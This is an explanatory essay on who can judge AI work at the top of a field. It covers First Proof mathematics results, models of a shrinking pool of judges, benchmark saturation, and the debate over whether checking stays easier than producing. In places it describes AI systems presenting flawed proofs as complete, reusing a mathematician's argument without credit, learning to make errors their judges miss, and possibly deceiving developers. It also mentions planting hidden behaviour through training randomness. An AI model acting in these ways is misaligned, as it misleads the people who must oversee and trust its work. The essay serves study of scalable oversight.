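# Who can judge AI work when it reaches the top of a field

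## What it means to be able to judge an expert answer

Judging expert work means saying whether a finished piece, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a legal argument, is correct or good. Members of most professions judge one another's work. Referees read scientific papers before journals publish them, and senior doctors review the decisions of junior ones. Since 2025, AI systems have begun to produce the kind of work that researchers publish, some of it at the level of the leading people in a field, and it has become less clear who can judge work at that level.

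In the First Proof project, for example, mathematicians who have solved a problem but not yet published the solution give the problem to AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which four systems attempted ten such problems. Problem 5 concerns a quantity that spreads like heat along a rod, while random noise disturbs it everywhere and a sharp extra push acts on it wherever its value is zero. The systems had to prove or disprove that the rod has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had already proved that it does, in four to five weeks of work. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the same conclusion and presented its argument as a complete proof.

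A layperson who opens that answer sees a typeset mathematical paper with the right conclusion. He could hardly tell it from a rival system's answer to the same problem, ProofCouncil's, which all three referees rated essentially flawless. A mathematician from another area could confirm the easier half, that an equilibrium exists, and would see that the harder half, that there is no second one, relies on a published theorem. She might well miss that the theorem covers all starting states of the rod except a set of probability zero, whereas ChatGPT applied it to every starting state. The difficulty lies in the omitted states, because a second equilibrium could consist entirely of them. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The referees, all specialists in the area, all recommended rejecting ChatGPT's answer. First Proof asked only specialists,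 so what the layperson and the outside mathematician would notice is inferred from the answer and the editors' remark.

A *judge* is a person who has to say whether a piece of work is correct or good. *Producing* means making a piece of work, and *checking* means deciding whether a finished one is right. A person may be able to do one and not the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Ernest Ryu had tried and failed a few times to settle a question from 1983 about a widely used optimisation method. In October 2025 he put it to ChatGPT, which gave him one wrong proof after another. Ryu threw out the wrong steps and fed the correct ones back. After about 12 hours he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. He could check steps that he had not found alone. The *checking margin* is how far above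 their own best work a person can still judge reliably. Much of the dispute over AI work is about how wide this margin is.

The *pool of judges* for an answer is the people who can judge it reliably in the time available. Even people working close to their own topic can be unreliable judges. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which computer scientists reconsidered cases where they and an AI model had disagreed about an answer. Those working just outside their own topic deferred to the model more often than those with expertise in the exact question. Some of this deference may be sensible, since the model's reasons can clear up a detail, but a judge who relies on the model being judged adds less to the pool than an independent one. The gap is clearer between experts and non-experts. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study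 of people taking a test with an AI assistant, experts tended to notice the assistant's fabrications and ignore them, and non-experts often did not.

The other limit is the judges' time. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem, and it paid them. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that they finished in two days a process that takes half a year or more for a typical proof. One of the organisers, Lauren Williams, told him that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". A pool of judges can therefore fail because the answers are too hard or because there are too many of them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, worries about the volume. He expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs to pile up faster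 than anyone can write them up readably.

An *arbiter* is the person, program or experiment that settles a dispute about correctness. For Problem 5, the arbiter was First Proof's editorial board, which turned the referees' reports into a single verdict.

### Correct, new, important, safe to act on

People who ask for a judgement may want to know any of four things, and someone who can answer one can't always answer the others.

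The referees of Problem 5 settled whether an answer was *correct*. A verdict of "correct" is only as reliable as the checking behind it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) separates a technical review, which vouches only for what the reviewer examined, from an independent derivation, which reaches the same conclusion by another argument. A mention in a reference work such as MathWorld is weaker evidence than either, since it does not show how far anyone has checked the proof. Correctness is also the question that a machine can settle. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It ran to about 17 million lines of code, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the full proof would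 be far too long for any human to check. He had written it in Lean, a language with a program that checks every logical step, and a day later the organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof.

To judge whether an answer is new, an expert has to know the literature as well as how to check a proof. Three systems solved First Proof's Problem 2, on a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands. All three reused the argument of a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, in some places line by line and with his labels, and none credited him. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found the omission "pretty shocking". A geometer who had never read his paper could have confirmed every line of the proofs and thought the idea was original. Under the rules, bad citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

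In the project's next round, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Of the ten answers from OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra, First Proof (2026) counted seven as correct and only four as adequately cited. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that several leading AI systems for mathematics verify whether a proof is right but have no method for establishing whether it is new.

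Judging whether a result *matters* involves a wider group of people, who disagree more. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the question has little relevance for many physicists because the theory's predictions already match the data, but mathematicians have put a million-dollar prize on it. Both groups may be right by their own standards, and checking the proof would not settle their disagreement.

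People also disagree about whether a correct proof is worth much if nobody understands it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Tao's view that mathematicians should treat a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after a program has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make understanding part of the definition of a proof. On their account, only people who could learn something from the Riemann result can say whether it matters, and so far there may be no such people.

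Whether an answer is *safe to act on* depends on the consequences of acting on it, and often on the circumstances of the person who acts. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated advice in the styles of experts, AI systems and online communities. They rated risk of financial harm separately from readability and clarity of reasoning. Participants found the community advice more readable than the AI advice by about half a standard deviation, but saw no significant difference in risk between the two. These ratings are impressions, since nobody followed the advice to test its financial results.

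A reader's impression of an answer may be unreliable when the reader lacks the training to see its dangers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI replies to people seeking emotional support, measures how often the majority vote of lay raters, drawn from a sample of 94 American adults, spots a behaviour that two experts confirm is there. A user who finds a reply comforting can judge whether it helped, but perhaps not whether it could do harm.

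### Why AI developers need judges

Developers depend on judges at three stages, one of which is training. Human raters compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model is then adjusted so that its answers score higher. If raters cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible one, the training rewards plausibility. Discussing proofs, where one might expect appearances to matter least, Tao similarly describes generative AI as optimising for the appearance of a satisfactory output.

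Developers also need judges to find out how well their models perform. In First Proof's first round, in February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. After experts had read them, the company estimated that at least five were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one answer the company had been confident in was wrong. The round had no formal grading, and the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The second round therefore had thirty referees.

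The last stage is deciding whether to rely on a system or on something it has made. OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. A committee of five physicists has the proof and wants to be sure it is correct before it is released, so OpenAI can announce the result but cannot yet vouch for it.

Developers have been replacing people with automatic signals for much of this work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves. It uses the word *evaluator* for anything that turns a piece of work into a quality signal, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another AI model or a human rater. "Better" has meaning in these systems only relative to some evaluator. In nearly all the papers, the signal is automatic but people still audit the results and decide what to deploy. Training a model on its own output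 works where the answers can be checked, as in programming and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't. The survey covers only what companies publish, which leaves out the most advanced practice. It also notes that no evaluator decides what deserves evaluation, which is the question of whether a result matters, asked one step earlier.

*Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Many proposals split a hard judgement into parts that a person can manage, or give the judge another AI system as an assistant or critic.

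### How close AI systems are to the top

The most careful measurement comes from mathematics. In October 2026 First Proof gave five AI systems ten new research problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers over two days. ProofCouncil, which calls several AI models repeatedly and has them check one another's work, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, for $36 in total. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists four correct answers for another system, three for Anthropic's entry, which declined to answer half the problems, and none for the only entrant that runs on an openly published model. In the June round, ProofCouncil had solved seven problems and OpenAI's entry, the older ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five. These are research problems of moderate size. Contributors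 to the June round estimated the effort at anywhere from a few hours to four or five months.

AI has also solved harder problems, though the evidence is weaker. On 6 October OpenAI released an unreleased model's answers to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had been given, and claims that 63% of the 372 are fully solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within four days, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, that one of the results would have earned a human author an instant Fields Medal, the field's most prestigious prize.

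Figures from outside mathematics are less informative about quality. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Chen and colleagues repeat the number and add that choosing which problems to work on was still holding the systems back.

People disagree about whether humans will still be able to judge AI answers as the answers improve. Some think the number of people who can assess them will fall from thousands to dozens and then to none. Others hold that checking an answer stays easier than producing one, so a specialist can still soundly judge work well beyond her own. A third view is that the limits of unaided people matter less than they seem to, because help from AI, proof-checking programs and experiments can do what the judges cannot.

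## The argument that the pool of judges shrinks to nothing

The argument that nobody will be able to judge AI work has four premises. Specialists in any field differ in skill, and few of them are near the top. A person needs nearly as much skill to judge a piece of work as to produce it. AI output keeps getting better. Human skill improves more slowly, if at all. If all of this is true, every advance in AI leaves some people unable to judge the newest work, and eventually no judges remain. The decline is gradual only because specialists differ in skill, since equally skilled specialists would all become unable to judge the newest work at about the same time.

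Some specialists are far better than others, but it is hard to measure how rare the best ones are. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) claim, without measuring it, that the ability to evaluate difficult work is approximately log-normally distributed in any profession, with most people bunched towards the bottom and a long, thin tail above them.

It is less clear how much skill a judge needs. Developers often pay large numbers of non-specialists to label data. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), this works for simple tasks such as labelling images, but non-specialists can't reliably judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate. So a judge needs to know the field. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that the judge must be about as good as whoever or whatever produced the work,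 and its opponents mostly attack that claim.

The best-supported premise is that AI output is improving. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI results with documented results of human experts and concludes that AI has rapidly overtaken the experts on many well-specified tasks with checkable answers. People are still better at long projects, at original ideas, and at judging how sure to be of an answer. But researchers can only show that an AI system beats experts where someone can mark the answers, so the evidence comes from the kind of work that is easiest to find judges for.

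We have little direct evidence on how fast human skill rises. Esposito and Zhang argue that top evaluators need years of professional practice and that higher pay alone cannot shorten that time. AI assistants might also change people's abilities, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats whether they erode them as the most important open question in the literature. Early evidence is mixed.

### The arithmetic

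Suppose a field has 10,000 specialists whose skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure the level of a piece of work on the same scale, in standard deviations above the average specialist. About one specialist in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. Suppose also that specialists can judge any work at or below their own level and nothing above it. If AI output is at level *c*, the number of judges is

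10,000 × (1 − Φ(*c*)),

where Φ(*c*) is the share of a normal population below *c*. Output two standard deviations above the average has about 228 judges, output at three has 14, and output at four has 0.3. The figure of 0.3 is an average over many fields of this size: about three in four would have no judge at all, and most of the others would have exactly one. Refereeing would break down sooner. First Proof used three referees for each problem, and in this example the pool falls to three people when output reaches about 3.4 standard deviations.

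The pool is larger if specialists can reliably judge work above their own level. With a checking margin of *m* standard deviations, the number of judges becomes 10,000 × (1 − Φ(*c* − *m*)). If the margin is one, about 1,587 specialists can judge output at two standard deviations, 228 at three and 14 at four. The table compares several margins.

| Level of AI output | No margin | Margin fixed at 1 | Margin of half the output level | Margin of 1 that then grows as fast as output |
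|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 1,587 | 1,587 | 1,587 |
| 3 | 14 | 228 | 668 | 1,587 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 14 | 228 | 1,587 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 62 | 1,587 |

A fixed margin delays the point when no judges are left but doesn't prevent it. If output rises by one standard deviation a year, a margin of one standard deviation delays that point by one year. Making the field ten times larger delays it by only about half a year, because the best person in 10,000 is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the average and the best in 100,000 about 4.3. If the margin grows half as fast as output, the decline takes twice as long. The pool stays the same size only if the margin grows as fast as output.

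Rising human skill has the same effect as a growing margin. Suppose output rises by *g* standard deviations a year, human skill by *h* and the margin by *r*. The pool shrinks if *g* is greater than *h* + *r*, and otherwise it does not. People who predict an empty pool assume that *h* and *r* will stay small. People who expect AI assistants to keep judges competent are in effect predicting a large *r*.

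### What is artificial in the model

Judges become less reliable gradually, rather than all at once, as the work gets harder, so several weaker judges may be able to replace a strong one. If fifteen specialists are each right 70% of the time about an answer above their level, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. But a plausible error, such as the misapplied theorem in ChatGPT's answer to First Proof's Problem 5, can mislead many people in the same way, and then a majority vote is little more reliable than one specialist's judgment.

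Experts may also disagree about work well within their competence. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) describes a study of whether extra instructions, called skills, improved AI-written plans for lung cancer research. Experts rated the plans, and the average gap between their scores for the same plan was larger than the gap between plans written with the skills and plans written without them. The cause may have been the rating scale, a lack of training for the raters, real ambiguity, or plans that were too similar. Whatever the cause, nobody could sort these experts into reliable and unreliable judges.

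The bell curve is an assumption. If skill is log-normal, as Esposito and Zhang believe, more people are far above the average. For example, if the logarithm of skill has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 445, 154 and 57 people can judge output at two, three and four standard deviations above the average, even with no margin. The pool still empties, but it doesn't fall to 0.3 until output is about ten standard deviations above the average. So how long the judges last depends heavily on the shape of a tail that nobody has measured.

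In the model, every judge also has unlimited time. Suppose AI systems produce 372 answers in one field, as many as OpenAI released across all of mathematics on 6 October, and each answer needs three referees. With 228 judges, each would have about five reports to write, but with 14, each would have about 80. In practice, the pool would be too small to do the work long before its last member fell behind the AI.

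Finally, the model ranks all specialists on a single scale. Someone with an average reputation may be the best judge of a paper on her exact topic, so a piece of work can have more judges than the model predicts. It can also have fewer, if judging it takes several kinds of skill at once.

### Work that joins two specialities

Work that combines two fields needs judges who know both, and there may be very few of them even if the work is not especially advanced in either. Suppose one in fifty of the 10,000 specialists also specializes in a second field, and an AI system writes a proof that draws on both fields, at two standard deviations above the average in each. If skill in one field is unrelated to skill in the other, the expected number of people at that level in both is 0.1, compared with 228 for a proof of the same level in one field. If people can judge work one standard deviation above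 their own level in each field, the expected number of judges rises to five. The true numbers for two fields are probably higher, since people who are strong in one field are more likely to be strong in the other.

The effect may matter more for AI output than for human work. A single model trains on the literature of many fields, so it can combine them more easily than most human authors.

Two specialists can sometimes divide the checking between them if each part of the argument belongs clearly to one field. But they may miss errors in steps that use a result from one field to solve a problem in the other, because each may assume the other has checked those steps. ChatGPT's misuse of a sound theorem on Problem 5 shows how such a step can fail.

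Esposito and Zhang describe a related shortage of people qualified to write tests for AI systems. Test writers have to know their field, judge cases that no written rule covers, understand how AI systems fail, and know how to design a test. A distinguished lawyer who doesn't know where AI systems go wrong may write questions that are too easy. Esposito and Zhang believe this combination of skills is rare in every profession, but they don't count the people who have it.

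### Tests that no longer measure progress

Tests of AI systems, usually called benchmarks, need people to write hard questions and supply correct answers. They are therefore one of the places where a shortage of judges shows early. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use the term *post-comprehension regime* for a situation in which the usual kind of test can no longer measure any significant improvement in the best AI models. At least one of four conditions holds in it:

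- People cannot reliably write questions at the limit of what AI can do.
- There is no answer key, because even if a model proposes an answer, people have no practical way to verify it.
- People cannot judge an answer as a whole.
- Labels such as "hard" lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

Marro and colleagues think that all of these conditions are likely to hold as AI improves. A useful question has to defeat current models, have a definite answer and take a reasonable amount of effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months producing the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. Making a question longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. Tools such as search engines and AI assistants let people check more, but somebody still has to operate them, interpret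 the results and trust the software. As solutions grow longer, that work also becomes too much for a person.

Their reasoning about difficulty labels gives some support to the premise that judging takes almost as much skill as producing. A problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, because its author left something out, because it relies on knowledge the reader lacks, or because it has no solution. A person has to solve the problem, or come close, to find out which. But this applies to judging questions, whereas someone judging an answer can also follow the reasoning that led to it step by step.

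Marro and colleagues believe the shift is already under way. The best score they cited on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 31.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. By September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. First Proof's October round is evidence against their view, because mathematicians could still write problems that showed differences between the systems and could still judge whole answers. But the problems all had known solutions, so the round is weak evidence of whether experts could judge an answer to an unsolved problem.

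Marro and colleagues propose keeping human judges but having them rule only on specific alleged errors. They accept that even this may one day become too hard.

Esposito and Zhang turn the shortage into a formal model. A system's test score *s* is its true quality *q*, plus a systematic bias ξ, plus random error ε divided by the validity of the test, *B*:

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*.

The validity *B* is a weighted sum of how well each question separates the best AI systems from one another. A question does this best when its difficulty θ is close to the ability *c* of the best systems. Questions far below or above *c* are useless because the systems either all answer correctly or all fail. A question also counts for less if it has leaked into the systems' training data.

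As *c* rises, more of the signal comes from the hardest questions. For example, suppose a test has four equally weighted questions, of difficulty 0, 1, 2 and 3, and no leaks. In one formula that fits the model, a question of difficulty θ contributes exp(−(θ − *c*)²/2) to the test's validity, *B*. When *c* is 1, *B* is 2.35 and the hardest question supplies 6% of it. When *c* is 3, *B* is 1.75 and the hardest question supplies 57%. When *c* is 5, the hardest question supplies 92%, but *B* has fallen to 0.15, and the random error in the scores is 16 times as large as when *c* was 1.

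Somebody then has to write new questions near the new value of *c*. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises ever more steeply with difficulty, because harder questions need rarer people. In their view, ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, since the larger group would mostly produce easy and medium questions. Because the model assumes this steep rise in cost, its mathematics cannot be evidence for it.

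Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation tasks through a company called micro1. They earned more per hour from these tasks than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for profession, credentials and experience. Since micro1 makes money by recruiting and supplying such experts, it benefits if AI developers believe that expert judgement is scarce. Even at face value, the figures show only that harder tasks pay better, not how many people can do them or whether that number is falling. The model is also about people who write questions, and an expert who can't write a question that defeats the best AI systems may still recognise a wrong answer to one.

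### Early statements of the worry

The oldest version of the worry is that even a large pool of judges is no help if each judge is too slow. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, when their criticism could no longer change anything.

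Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also doubted whether people would be able to judge AI work. In 2012, in a debate over whether an AI that only gives advice would be safe, one of them imagined a system that proposes a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer. People would not be able to check that the protein folds as predicted, so they would have to trust the answer.

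*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight among its five practical research problems. It focuses mainly on goals that take too many resources for people to check often during training, even if they could check any single case. Taylor et al. (2016), citing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argue that if methods for keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions fail as the systems become more intelligent, a large gap will open between what people can achieve safely with AI and what they can achieve efficiently. Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, an article about Christiano's work, asks, "If humans cannot understand and evaluate these machines, how will they control them?"

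Developers cannot simply reject whatever the judges don't understand, because some of it may be good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended, and the move turned the game in its favour. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), developers want more solutions like this one but want to avoid degenerate solutions with undesired results. A judge who saw only the move might have rejected it as a mistake. The result of the game settled whether the move was good, but much professional work has no such result.

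This calculation may overestimate the number of judges, because it assumes that people can always judge work at their own level. Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that overseeing an AI system can be difficult even for someone more intelligent than the system, because the system often has information about its own work that the overseer lacks. For example, an AI can copy a picture after seeing only that picture, but a judge may have to compare the result with every picture in existence to be sure it is original. The uncredited Möbius-band proofs in First Proof's June round posed the same problem for any judge who did not know Schwartz's paper. Judges in this position have a negative checking margin. If specialists could judge only work at least one standard deviation below their own level, output at two standard deviations above the mean would have 14 judges instead of 228.

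In Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, an eight-year-old has to hire an adult and can assess the candidates only by how they behave. All the adults, including those who would serve the child badly, can easily pass any test the child invents. The bell-curve model leaves this possibility out, because it treats the level of AI output as independent of who is judging. Since training rewards whatever the judges approve, a system can learn to make the errors they miss. Its errors may then be harder to find than its general level of skill would suggest.

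## The argument that checking stays easier than producing

People able to judge AI work will quickly become scarce only if judging work takes nearly as much skill as producing it, and many AI researchers think it doesn't. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check the finished grid in a minute. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly check whether the site works.

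### Spectators, buyers and referees

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it, and called this "a very general property that holds across many domains". Football spectators can tell which team is playing well, although few of them could play at that level. Buyers compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend on their jobs. If those assessments carried no information, Leike argues, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped the assessments would outcompete the rest.

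His figures come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours and that reviewing one takes 12, with four referees spending three hours each. Even so, reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The referees did better than chance, but they were deciding only whether a paper was good enough for the conference, and two committees can agree about a paper while both miss the same error.

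Leike also argues that if research were as hard to judge as to produce, someone who solved a problem could not convince her colleagues, because they would have to solve it themselves to know she was right. Researchers do build on results they did not find, so their checking margin must usually be above zero. The argument is no reason to think the margin is large, because the colleagues who accept a new result are often about as skilled as the person who found it.

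Christiano similarly argues that people delegate work only when judging the result takes less effort than doing the work themselves, and that they delegate all the time. In his own field, theoretical computer science, he thinks a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that she could not have had. Physicists could confirm that general relativity explained the observations far more easily than they could have devised it. An engineer can find out whether a new chip is good by running programs on it. Christiano expects checking to be easier than producing in almost every area of research and development.

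But his judges do more than read. They run the chip, question the programmer, ask for tests, and in machine learning may need someone to repeat the experiment. A referee who has only the paper is less able to judge the work.

Neither man's argument requires unaided judges to keep up with AI indefinitely, and Leike says they won't. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not grow as AI improves. In the bell-curve model, this makes the margin positive but fixed, which only delays the point when no judges are left. He hopes AI assistants will extend the margin. For example, a person who could not find a bug in a large program can often confirm one that an assistant points out. He also thinks the method only has to work until people have supervised a good deal of AI research on alignment.

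### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Leike's most precise example comes from the mathematics of computation. Computer scientists call a method quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or its cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some quick method can answer. The class NP contains the ones where every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a quick method can confirm. Every question in P is also in NP, because a judge can ignore the certificate and quickly work out the answer herself.

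For the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the certificate is 89, which one multiplication confirms, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone without the certificate could divide 8,633 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt.

The gap between multiplying two primes and recovering them from their product widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes of 1,000 digits each. Multiplying them by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a split second. Recovering them by trying each prime in turn would take more than 10⁹⁹⁵ divisions. Better methods exist, but Cook considers the task practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on its difficulty.

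Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, though most computer scientists believe it. Even if it is, the asymmetry between checking and finding holds only for questions in NP, which by definition have "yes" answers that are quick to check. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Leike and Christiano, restates the lesson to say that checking is easier than finding among problems whose solutions are easy to check. As he remarks, this is a much less impressive claim, and it leaves open which expert questions have easily checked answers.

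The definition also covers only the "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists for every very large sudoku without one. Experts often have to confirm that something is absent, such as a security hole in a program or a dangerous side effect of a medicine.

### A program that halts

Wentworth also gives an example in which producing is easier than checking. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, is easy because a single line that prints a word will do. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

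To see why, suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when run on its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts if H predicts that the program runs forever. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly when H predicts that it won't. So H is wrong about D, and no program can do what H was supposed to do.

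Christiano replied that people who delegate work don't have to accept borderline cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of finding instruments precise enough to judge it. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can say "try again".

Other readers replied that a judge has to check only one answer. No single method can determine for every program whether it halts, but anyone can see that the one-line program does.

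How hard an answer is to check also depends on what comes with it. If the task is to produce a 2,000-digit number with exactly two prime factors, the producer can multiply two large primes. A judge who receives only the product would have to factor it, which is practically impossible. If she also requires the two primes, a computer can confirm the answer almost at once. Mathematicians already expect a proof with every theorem.

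A judge who rejects whatever lacks evidence will also reject some good work. Leike imagines an AI system that writes code relying on a certain number being prime. The number is prime, but the system is going on something like intuition and can offer no evidence. The judge has to throw the code away and perhaps use something much slower. He also discusses a system that can design a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain the predictions. Trials might show that the drug works but miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike concedes that people could not evaluate such drugs as well as the system could design them, but he doubts that the problem is common.

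Wentworth's main answer is that this strategy works only if the judge notices that she is unsure, and a dishonest producer looks for work that seems obviously fine. Leike accepts that such work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can plant a hidden behaviour in it, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the training code. If the code might do damage when it runs, she also cannot test it first, and Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

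Christiano agrees that hidden flaws are hard to find, because an attacker can put one anywhere and a defender has to search everywhere. But he argues that once someone has found a flaw, others can easily confirm it. The finder can show them a *witness*, a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample, that proves an answer wrong and can be checked on its own. After looking at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, Christiano thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. He asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out.

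Wentworth said that he wouldn't expect to notice such holes even if they were common, so the lack of examples proves little. Christiano answered that people can look for holes that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only experts can confirm, and can settle a dispute about a hole by using it to break in. Christiano's answer seems stronger for software, because an attack either works or fails. Wentworth's doubt is harder to dismiss for a legal argument or a research plan, where nobody can run the attack. Confirming every reported flaw also doesn't show that no others remain.

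### Flaws that buyers don't look for

Wentworth's stronger objection concerns ordinary purchases. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched any object in his house in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, a desk and screen may hold the user's neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and when his neck hurts hours later, he has to work out why. Wentworth and Christiano had also argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow some of the room's air outside, so that warm air leaks in to replace it. A buyer feels the cold air from the front but doesn't notice the warm air leaking in. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

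Wentworth finds the same difficulty in professional work. A customer can run a contractor's code but can't easily tell whether it is secure. A reader of a paper on how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery can look for suspicious statistics, but usually can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right. Wentworth believes that most of the difficulty in many fields is knowing which questions to ask, which takes expertise. A non-programmer asks whether the program works, whereas a good programmer also asks whether somebody else could understand and change it. If Wentworth is right, a judge needs much of the producer's skill, even when each check is easy.

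Rohin, a researcher closer to Christiano's view, replied that Wentworth had answered a different claim. Christiano holds that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against this claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Other readers added that people can tell whether a bottle holds water without knowing how to make one, and that they benefit greatly from buying things they could not make.

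The reply is right about what Christiano claimed, but a judge who is better at checking than at producing may still not be good enough. Wentworth had made this point about refereeing, which he said seems easy because referees don't have to catch every error. Almost nobody would feel competent to referee, he argued, if the penalty for missing one were death. Christiano answered that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that for most delegation a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough.

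The two sides disagree most about work in which one missed flaw could be disastrous. Mark, another reader who shares much of Christiano's outlook, accused Wentworth of moving from "some properties are hard to check" to "most important properties are hard to check". Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough if people's survival depends on it, such as whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. Mark thought developers could learn from the simpler kinds of deception they detect, and change or stop the training that produces them. But he too thought it unlikely that selecting against visible deception would be enough for a very powerful system. He also denied that Christiano thinks checking is easy in general, since Christiano considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at a job.

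Household goods are a limited test of this argument because the people judging them are shoppers. Wentworth himself suspects that the engineers often know about the flaws, and he blames badly run organisations and market pressure for the ones that remain. So competent judges of refrigerators exist, but they aren't the people buying them. As long as specialists can judge AI work, a buyer can hire one. If AI output passes the level of every specialist, specialists will be as poorly placed to judge it as shoppers are to judge a refrigerator.

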